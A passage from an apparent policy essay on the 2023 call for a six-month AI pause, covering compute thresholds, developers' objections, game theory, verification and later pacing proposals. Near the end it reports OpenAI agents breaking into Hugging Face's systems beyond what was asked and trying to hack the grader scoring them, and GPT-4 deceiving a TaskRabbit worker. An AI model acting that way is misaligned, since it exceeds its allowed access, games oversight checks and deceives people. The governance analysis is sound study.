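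The choice of reading affects the work on existing systems that FLI encouraged during the pause. Under the capability reading, a lab improving GPT-4 might at some point have had to stop. Under the size reading, it could have continued indefinitely, since post-training usually adds no parameters. Under the compute reading, the answer would depend on whether fine-tuning compute counts toward the model's total. Epoch AI's database records it separately from the base model's total, and under that convention the lab could also have continued.

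Sam Altman faced the same choice of measures two months after the letter. In his opening statement to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (reproduced in Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Asked later about the threshold, he said that an amount of compute would be the easiest to set, but that it would have to change over time and might need to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to list specific capabilities and require a licence for any model that had them, which would be harder to do but more accurate. His description of the trade-off is about right, and later models have strengthened the case against a fixed compute threshold.

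*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes a more recent proposal that falls between these two measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss has some of the advantages of both measures. A lab can forecast it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and check it during the run. It also reflects better methods, which compute does not.

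But loss depends only on pretraining, so a limit on it would have treated the three Sonnet models as equally powerful. Kaplan worries that labs would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which might create other safety problems. Companies also measure loss on different text, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. That would have been a serious obstacle in 2023, when every other lab would have had to compare itself with GPT-4. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI does. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes.

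### The compute lines in later laws

Governments mostly chose compute. Two numbers recur, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 lies between them.

| Rule | Line | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Developers report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks | Has applied since August 2025 |
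| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers publish safety frameworks; developers report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal for a US law | 10^25 FLOP | Developers test models and publish the results; government may block release | Proposed in June 2026 |

These rules determine who has to report, test or publish, but none of them stops anyone from training a model. A badly placed threshold therefore does less harm than it would in a pause. A developer just above the EU's threshold has to do more paperwork, while one just above FLI's would have had to halt its main project.

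The higher threshold, 10^26, came first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to the executive order, which President Biden signed about five weeks after the six-month window closed. California kept 10^26 in SB 53 after President Trump had revoked the order. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, both of which take effect at the start of 2027.

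The EU's lower threshold is also less rigid. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one because of its capabilities. The Act uses compute as a first guess about capability, much as FLI suggested in the FAQ, and lets officials correct it.

Neither number would have worked well for the pause. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly have stopped nothing, because the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed it is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have prevented OpenAI from training GPT-4 again. It would also have prevented competitors using similar methods from catching up with GPT-4, which FLI had meant to allow.

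The number of models above each threshold has grown quickly. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might be. It expects about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 if the trend continues. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that these counts may miss some of the most capable models and include some that used less compute than outsiders thought.

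Anthropic has concluded that the American threshold is too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the views of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic accepted 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish argues that the higher threshold can miss capable models, and cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that fell outside the rules for this reason. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, though, lowering a threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

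EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, considers 10^25 FLOP far too low. He says it is about 100 times below what leading models use, and that it could burden small developers and help the richest labs. Kaplan's figures are hard to reconcile with the first point, because they put several leading models within a factor of ten of the line. The worry about small developers is reasonable for a rule based on compute alone, but Anthropic proposed a second condition. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June applies to companies building the most capable models, which Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* describes as those with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research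 and development. A small company would be exempt even if its model passed 10^25 FLOP, however capable that model was.

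## Why did no lab adopt the pause and no government impose it?

The leading developers gave two main reasons for not pausing. Some doubted that six months without training would achieve much, and some would not stop while their competitors carried on. In March 2023, governments had no law ready for stopping a training run, and the US senators who discussed a moratorium in public mostly opposed one. Nobody had a way to check that a lab had stopped.

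### What the developers said

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had said very little by 30 March, according to Meyer's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded the next day on the podcast Hard Fork. According to Mollman's *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023), Pichai liked the spirit of the letter and took it as a conversation starter, but did not see how a pause would work. When the hosts asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, he asked what that would mean if other companies weren't stopping. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He supported regulation but did not ask for a moratorium.

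Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, refused to sign. He later said that a pause would be useless if only the signatories stopped, that it would have to include China, and that nobody could have monitored it. He also thought a halt might make matters worse, because chips would keep improving in the meantime.

"I don't see people pausing the research," Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference on 12 April, as Capelouto reported in *Microsoft president* (2023). He added that six months would do nothing if regulation paused too, and that he would rather see governments move faster. But FLI wanted regulators to use the six months, not to pause as well. PYMNTS's *Microsoft President* describes a CBS interview in which Smith also doubted that China would join.

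Sam Altman responded for OpenAI at MIT on 13 April. He complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said OpenAI was not training it and would not for some time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reports that he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. He agreed that safety standards must rise as models become more capable, but did not think the letter was the best way to achieve this.

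The published letter makes no claim about GPT-5, so that complaint was no reason to refuse the final request. Altman's more serious complaint was that FLI had left out the things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which he said had safety problems of their own. OpenAI had just introduced plugins that let GPT-4 browse the web and run code. The pause would not have applied to plugins, because it covered only the training of more powerful models.

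Altman gave a fuller answer at the Senate hearing of 16 May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether they would pause for six months. (The rush transcript that Hendrix published runs part of Altman's reply together with Hawley's question.) Altman said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, but that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He wanted models to have to pass audits, adversarial testing and safety standards before training. He wasn't sure what labs would do after a six-month stop, and asked "do we pause for another six?" He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, so his objection was mainly to a pause that would end on a set date, which he called a "calendar clock pause".

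Anthropic presented itself as unusually concerned with safety, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because labs had no good use for the time. He says the models could not yet act coherently as agents, or deceive and cheat to any significant degree, so studying how to make them safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The essay argues for slowing down now, which gave Amodei a reason to stress how much had changed since 2023. But his explanation is close to what Altman said at the time, that the letter did not identify where a pause was needed.

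Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. Pranksters had added his name to the list of signatories. Aidan Gomez, who ran the startup Cohere, also objected, calling the request "not plausibly implementable" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn't think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Christina Montgomery of IBM told Hawley that she wasn't sure how practical a pause was, and that companies should use the time to prioritise ethics without stopping development.

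### Signatories with their own AI companies

Elon Musk signed the letter in March and launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. He said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, 2023).

When Musk founded xAI, he added one more competitor to the group that would have to agree to a pause. This did not breach the pause, since the company had no products in July and FLI's exemption would have let it train models up to GPT-4's level. One of his first employees, Kyle Kosic, formerly of OpenAI, considered monopolisation by a couple of companies the biggest danger of AI. Anyone who believes that will want more developers at the frontier, which makes a joint halt harder to arrange.

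Musk saw no inconsistency in supporting the pause and then joining the race to build AI. At a conference in France in June, he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to state his view for the record. In July he said he would still press pause if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic, according to Business Insider. Since artificial general intelligence seemed to be coming anyway, he thought the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant" (Fortune, 2023).

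Emad Mostaque of Stability AI also signed, and urged companies to put "commercial priorities to the side". This was easier for him than for Altman because Stability was best known for generating images, and a halt to language models above GPT-4 would have done little harm to its business.

Some signatories did not want the exact pause the letter called for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, told the senators that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He preferred a moratorium on deployment, so that no company could release a system to 100 million people without outside review. He also agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

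### Two versions of the incentive problem

The Future of Life Institute hoped that a joint public commitment would free the labs to stop. Whether it would have done so depends on how each lab ranked the possible outcomes. Suppose there are only two labs, and each either pauses or trains. The illustrative numbers in the two tables below show how much each lab likes each outcome, with Lab A's score first.

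If FLI was right that the labs wanted a pause, the choice looks like this:

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A trains** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both labs like a joint pause best. But a lab that pauses alone gets nothing, so each will train if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because all a lab needs is enough assurance about its rival. If Lab A thinks Lab B will pause with probability p, then pausing is worth 4p to Lab A, and training is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is better when

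4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), that is, when p > 2/3

A believable promise could therefore be enough, but coordinating a pause gets harder with more labs. If a lab had five rivals and thought each was 90% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all five would stop would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. That is below two-thirds, so a lab that needed every rival to stop would keep training.

Now swap two of the scores, so that a lab likes best of all to train while its rival has stopped:

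| | Lab B pauses | Lab B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A trains** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by training whatever Lab B does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 2 instead of 0 if B trains. Both labs would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but promising to pause doesn't help, because each gains by breaking the promise. There has to be a penalty for training. A penalty of more than 1 point would be enough to make a lab pause if its rival did, and more than 2 would make it pause whatever its rival did. Imposing the penalty requires someone to be able to detect the training.

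The best-known account of the labs' motives comes from Max Tegmark, who told The Guardian (2023) in September 2023 that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other", so no company could pause alone. He said competition had become so intense that he had not expected the letter to stop them. He told Albergotti much the same, adding that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Tegmark named no company, and he had an interest in presenting the labs as willing. Still, Pichai's question about what a pause would mean if others carried on fits the account well.

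Tegmark's account fits both tables, since in each the labs prefer a joint pause to a joint race but won't pause alone. The tables differ in what the labs would do if they trusted each other. In the assurance game, a lab has good reason to announce that it will stop if the others do, because it loses nothing if they refuse and gets its favourite outcome if they accept. None of the developers' statements above contains such an offer. OpenAI would have given up little by making one, since Altman said it had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months, but he still rejected the idea.

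The public evidence therefore fits the second table better, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. For several labs, even that table probably overstates the value of a pause. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei feared pausing alone, but they also thought a six-month halt would do little good even if everyone joined. Changing the 3, 3 in the second table to 1, 1 represents this view. Both labs then prefer the race to the joint pause and would reject the pause even with perfect enforcement. FLI would have had to persuade them that the pause was worth having before it could solve the problem of trust.

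By 2026 many people at the labs wanted a way to slow AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories also acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down by itself. Their statement made the conditional offer that was missing in 2023, to slow down if others did too, although it concerned a slowdown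 at some later time and not a halt on a fixed date.

Signatures on the employee letter were spread unevenly across the labs. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a first-evening count of 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, using employee numbers from LinkedIn. It also notes that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. A pause including "all key actors" would have needed xAI too.

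Labs have also shown that they can pause alone for a short time. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies did so even though they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Altman had allowed for such pauses in 2023, for cases where a lab finds something it does not understand. A company that has just lost control of its own models gains from fixing them whatever its rivals do, so the score of 0 for pausing alone is too low in that case. That motive is much weaker before anything has gone wrong, which is when FLI was asking labs to pause.

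### Why no government imposed a moratorium

FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause, but no government had a law designed for that. The United States had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which let companies accept the risks they found. The country also required licences for exporting advanced chips to certain countries, but these had no effect on an American lab training a model at home. A president might have tried to use emergency powers, though nobody had tested whether they could stop a training run.

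Existing regulators mostly had powers over products and data. The FAQ reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the same week to stop new GPT releases. The FTC issued no such order, and because it polices unfair and deceptive business practices, a successful complaint would more likely have blocked a release than a training run. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 under European privacy law. No government came closer to a halt in those months, but the block only stopped Italians from using a finished system, and OpenAI's research continued.

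The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Britain had an Office for Artificial Intelligence but no AI law. The government published its plans for regulation on 29 March 2023, a day after the letter came out, and proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, at first without new legislation.

Congress could have passed a law imposing a pause, but the senators at the May hearing showed little appetite for one. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Booker said there would be no pause because there was no body to enforce one and "this thing is a race". Hawley, who had raised the moratorium, suggested letting people sue AI companies for harm. Several senators liked the idea of a new agency, but Blumenthal told the companies that they would "run circles around" any agency without enough money and scientific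 expertise. Creating and staffing an agency would have taken far longer than six months.

Governments took other steps instead of imposing a pause. The US Senate held hearings, and the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October. The British government called a summit on AI safety for November. Tegmark regarded the hearings and the summit as signs that the letter had worked, but he told Albergotti in September that the United States still had no AI regulation.

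The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not make it easy for governments to use the letter's fallback, a government moratorium. *Policymaking in the Pause*, the brief for policymakers that FLI published on 12 April 2023, makes seven recommendations, none of them a moratorium. FLI said governments could act on them whether or not the labs stopped. Most of them add detail to the governance measures in the letter. For instance, developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm even if they were not careless, safety research would get at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory, and chatbots would have to disclose what they are.

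FLI's recommendation closest to the pause would require a risk assessment before a developer gets access to large amounts of computing power. A government that could refuse access until it had seen a satisfactory assessment could block a training run before it began, for an indefinite period. But FLI left the details to legislators. A government that wanted to order the six-month pause in April 2023 would have had to write the law itself, defining the threshold, who had to comply and the penalty.

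### Did antitrust law or public opinion stand in the way?

Antitrust law gave companies some reason to be cautious about agreeing to a pause together. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed not to train better models for six months, they would have been agreeing not to improve their products. The large American carmakers were also accused of agreeing to hold back a technology, pollution controls, when the US Justice Department sued them in 1969, and they settled. A pause for safety has a much better purpose, but a court might still have had to decide whether that purpose made the agreement lawful.

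This probably did not stop the labs from pausing in 2023. None of the executives quoted above mentioned it at the time, and each company could have paused on its own, without an agreement. A government-ordered moratorium would also have avoided the problem. The legal problem became more pressing when labs began to want coordination. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing.

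Another complaint about competition concerns policy more than law. Kahn reports that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, considered a moratorium unrealistic unless governments enforced it, and thought government enforcement would be anti-competitive. Pichai also thought that only governments could make a pause work, but neither he nor Ng wanted them to order one.

Public opinion seems to have been on FLI's side, so voter opposition is unlikely to explain why governments didn't act. Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that in a recent poll, about two-thirds of Americans wanted "some kind of pause" and only a small minority opposed it. He didn't name the poll, and "some kind of pause" is much broader than a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. People can also support a pause without caring enough to vote on it.

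### What checking a pause would have required

FLI wanted the pause to be "verifiable". To verify a pause, an inspector has to find out where the large clusters of chips are, what they are running, and whether a company is hiding anything.

Finding the chips is the easiest part. Tegmark pointed out that few companies make them, and that the largest sites use megawatts of power and are visible from space. An Nvidia A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 25,000 of them, about as many as GPT-4's run may have needed, use roughly 10 megawatts before cooling. A satellite can photograph a building with that kind of power supply, but many ordinary data centres are as large, and satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for users.

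FLI suggested in its brief that governments monitor the use of compute in data centres, and that chip sellers and cloud companies check who their customers are. Customer checks matter because a lab can rent chips instead of owning them, as Chinese companies had already done to get around American export controls. FLI also wanted chips with built-in software that alerts regulators to unauthorised large training runs. It cited a scheme by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, the developer keeps a record of each run, and inspectors compare the two. Putting chips like that into data centres would have taken years.

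Without special chips, inspectors can still work from a company's own training logs, which record how many chips each job used and for how long. They add up the jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Whatever the logs don't explain might conceal a secret run:

hidden compute = unexplained share × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

If a site had 25,000 A100s running at 40% of their peak speed, and its logs left 10% of the chips' time unexplained over the six months, that time would be enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Inspectors could conclude that the site had not trained anything larger without accounting for every chip. But a company with five such sites could have hidden a run of GPT-4's size if it could spread the training across all of them. Inspectors would also have to visit often, because a single site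 using all its chips could complete a GPT-4-sized run in about eleven weeks. A visit only at the end of the six months would be too late to prevent it.

This checks only compute. If "more powerful" meant more capable, someone would also have had to test the models, including unreleased ones.

The laws that followed provided little of this. Biden's order required companies to report computing clusters only if their peak speed exceeded 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of the size OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 would not have reached that threshold. The 2025 proposal for global compute governance also depends on someone being able to detect the training runs it would block. When the labs' employees asked Washington in July 2026 to help develop tools to pace AI, they were asking for much of what FLI's pause had needed three years earlier.

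### Embedded evaluators

Amodei has proposed the most concrete way to check what happens inside a lab. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The team would come from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei calls this the key step for making any commitment about pacing verifiable, and compares it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for other companies, and Amodei wants governments to require it of them.

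A team like this in each leading lab would have solved a large part of FLI's problem. Its members could read the training logs and talk to the engineers, so they would quickly notice a prohibited training run. They could also judge a model's capability before its release, which can't be done by counting chips. The penalty in the second payoff table works only if violations are detected, and they would detect them.

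Evaluators would not provide the penalty, though. Bank supervisors work for regulators with legal powers, but until a government requires access, METR's staff can enter only the labs that agree to admit them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses of summer 2026 were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". That would require every leading lab to admit evaluators and accept the same limits.

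Amodei's plan leaves this to two later steps. First, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, a step in which he expects verification to be difficult. He also says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so even if the whole plan succeeded, it would verify a slower pace rather than the stop FLI requested. Hassabis, who had asked who would monitor a pause, moved in a similar direction. According to Semafor, in July 2026 he proposed a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown between labs if it found major risks. His proposal, too, would tie the slowdown to a safety finding rather than a set date.

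Smith was less impressed by the change in attitude. In June 2026, after Anthropic had written about the benefits of slowing down, Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026) quoted him advising anyone who wants a global treaty to slow down to "take your foot off the accelerator."

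## What were the six months meant to achieve, and do the objections hold?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped that companies racing each other would stop and agree on shared safety protocols for proceeding more safely. In its policy brief of 12 April 2023, FLI tied the pause to those protocols more tightly than it had in the letter. It described the request as a pause until labs had protocols in place to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Under that wording, labs could restart on 22 September at the earliest.

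Supporters also wanted people to learn from the models they already had. In the brief, FLI quotes Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who wanted "a little bit of experience" of how people use and misuse these systems before companies raced to build the next one. GPT-4 had been public for eight days on the date of the letter. If users discover a flaw when a developer is already training the successor, it may be too late to change that training. Stuart Russell gave AI researchers a reason to want caution for their own sake when he said that Chernobyl destroyed lives and also decimated the nuclear industry.

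The remaining purpose of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was political. A pause would give slow-moving governments a chance to catch up. FLI admitted that the governance work would take more than six months, so its FAQ claimed only that the letter and the pause could "help channel the political will". As early evidence, FLI pointed to UNESCO, which had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. The letter could serve this purpose even if no lab stopped, because the request alone might get politicians' attention.

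### What the signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses (26%). They spoke to 21 of the respondents, and the others filled in a short form. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The study was a course paper, and they acknowledge that the sample was tiny and left out experts who disagreed with the letter.

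Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that a letter with such prominent names could have a public impact. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market.

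Some did like the idea of a halt. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody a chance to breathe, and that the letter gave companies cover to be cautious. Others were thinking of governments or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures would not make a difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

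Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and early May, after Microsoft and OpenAI had publicly dismissed the pause. By then, people who had hoped for a pause in March may have misremembered how much they had hoped for. Still, the finding fits what Elon Musk and Gary Marcus said about their own signatures, so many probably did sign to raise an alarm.

If that was the aim, the letter did fairly well. Goudarzi (2023) reports that on 30 May more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it, though neither had supported the pause. The statement was much easier to sign than the letter because it committed nobody to anything. In September, the Future of Life Institute listed what had followed its letter, including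 emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. But the institute was assessing its own campaign, and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention to AI anyway.

Some people who worry about AI doubt that the letter helped. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it a mistake and an overreach. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written the week the letter came out, raised the concern that if the labs paused and then went straight back to building powerful models six months later, people might conclude that the pause had been meaningless. A request that everyone ignores could also make the next one easier to ignore. There is little sign that this happened, given that more than 1,100 lab employees asked in July 2026 for the means to slow down.

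### Was there anything useful to do in 2023?

Dario Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of getting a model to do what people intend. He says current models, by contrast, offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

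Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

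People disagreed with his view of 2023's models at the time. The Planned Obsolescence post called the arrival of GPT-4 "an obvious golden age for alignment work" because researchers finally had models strong enough for experiments on how they work, how to change their behaviour and how to notice when they deceive. The post predicted that five years of such work could achieve a lot. GPT-4 could already deceive people in a small way. FLI noted in its FAQ that OpenAI had documented how the model could, when prompted, trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

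This disagreement matters because a halt is worth different amounts at different times. Let a be the date when models first become worth studying for alignment, and b the date when they become dangerous. Researchers then have

b − a

in which to learn from useful models. Suppose that a halt of length d delays progress by its full length. If it comes before a, it moves both dates back by d, and researchers still have only b − a. If it comes between a and b, they have

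b − a + d

If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to study, a pause that year would have given alignment researchers no extra time with useful models, but if the blog's author is right, they would have gained up to six months.

Governments would have gained the time in either case, because a legislature can pass a law and an agency can hire inspectors whatever the current models can do. Amodei's objection is therefore a good argument against a pause for alignment research, but not against a pause to let governments catch up, as FLI hoped they would.

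Labs could also have spent the six months writing missing tests for dangerous abilities and trying them on GPT-4, even if it did nothing alarming. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett surveyed the tests then available. They knew of tests for power-seeking and of efforts to build tests for deception, manipulation and a model's awareness of its own situation. They knew of no standard tests for exploiting software vulnerabilities or developing weapons, although OpenAI had hired experts to probe GPT-4 for both.

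Altman, the best-known defender of the objection that "there is nothing to do with the time" gained by slowing down, now also supports pacing, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. The article also reports that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising outside evaluators employee-like access. Some other technology leaders resent the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own.

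In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. There are grounds for suspicion about who would benefit. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says it would be convenient for Anthropic if competitors paused while its own billions in revenue continued. The blogger also recalls that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. That is a fair reason to distrust a company's forecasts. But the main incident behind Amodei's change of mind had already happened and involved a competitor's models, so accepting it as evidence doesn't require trusting Anthropic's predictions.

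### Was six months long enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, refrained from signing because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed. But it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, or 30 years. He also thought that a failed attempt would kill everyone, so people could not learn from it as they do in other fields.

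James Koppel, a signatory who has worked on advanced programming tools, held a similar view. He told Struckman and Kupiec that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. He argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind. On that view, a pause of fixed length is enough only if it removes the danger.

The objection also holds for people with much milder worries, because governance measures took far longer than six months to arrive. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 28 months after the letter. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after 33 months, and Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, after 42 months. A pause that expired in September 2023 would have covered about a fifth of the wait for the EU's rules. Governments might have acted faster if the labs had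 stopped, but they might also have felt less urgency, since no model more powerful than GPT-4 would have been in training.

FLI had already conceded that the work would take longer, so its defence has to be that a short pause was a useful first step. Labs that had stopped once would have learned how to announce a halt, verify it and restart, and they would have shown that stopping was possible. The Planned Obsolescence post left open whether a small request would lead to larger efforts or mislead people about how much was needed. Either way, six months was too short for what FLI wanted done. Even Amodei's estimate of the useful time, a year or two, is two to four times as long.

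### Would rivals have caught up?

FLI's answer in the FAQ was that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system they may be unable to control. The first half of that answer can be checked roughly. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and halts for d months while a rival carries on at its usual speed. Afterwards the lead is

L − d

months. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release. Another Chinese lab may have done so earlier, so 21 months is the most that China can have been behind, counted from release to release. Taking six months off that would have left 15. If the lead had been only eight months, the same halt would have left two.

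The compute figures also support FLI as far as rivals with few chips are concerned. In its policy brief, FLI cited an estimate that OpenAI had used about 700% more compute for GPT-4 than Google had for Minerva, the next closest model. That is eight times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, a lab that could afford only Minerva's compute would have needed

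log 8 / log 6 ≈ 1.16 years

or about 14 months, to match GPT-4 through better methods alone.

But Google had plenty of chips and could have trained a larger model. The pause would have allowed that up to GPT-4's level, so FLI's reply was much weaker when applied to OpenAI's American competitors than to China. Planned Obsolescence points out that OpenAI may have been the only lab in a position to obey or defy the request. Its competitors could have spent the six months rushing to train models the size of GPT-4. OpenAI would have felt more pressure when the pause ended, and might have planned an even larger training run than before.

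Matthew Barnett, a critic of the pause quoted in a comment under the post, took this further. He argued that one clear leader is safer than several closely matched developers, because a leader with a margin has room to slow down when it approaches something dangerous. A halt in 2023 would have used up some of OpenAI's margin on models that few people thought dangerous. This argument is better than the simple fear of losing a race because it should worry even people who care only about safety. But it assumes that the leader would slow down when necessary, and OpenAI might have used its margin to stay ahead instead.

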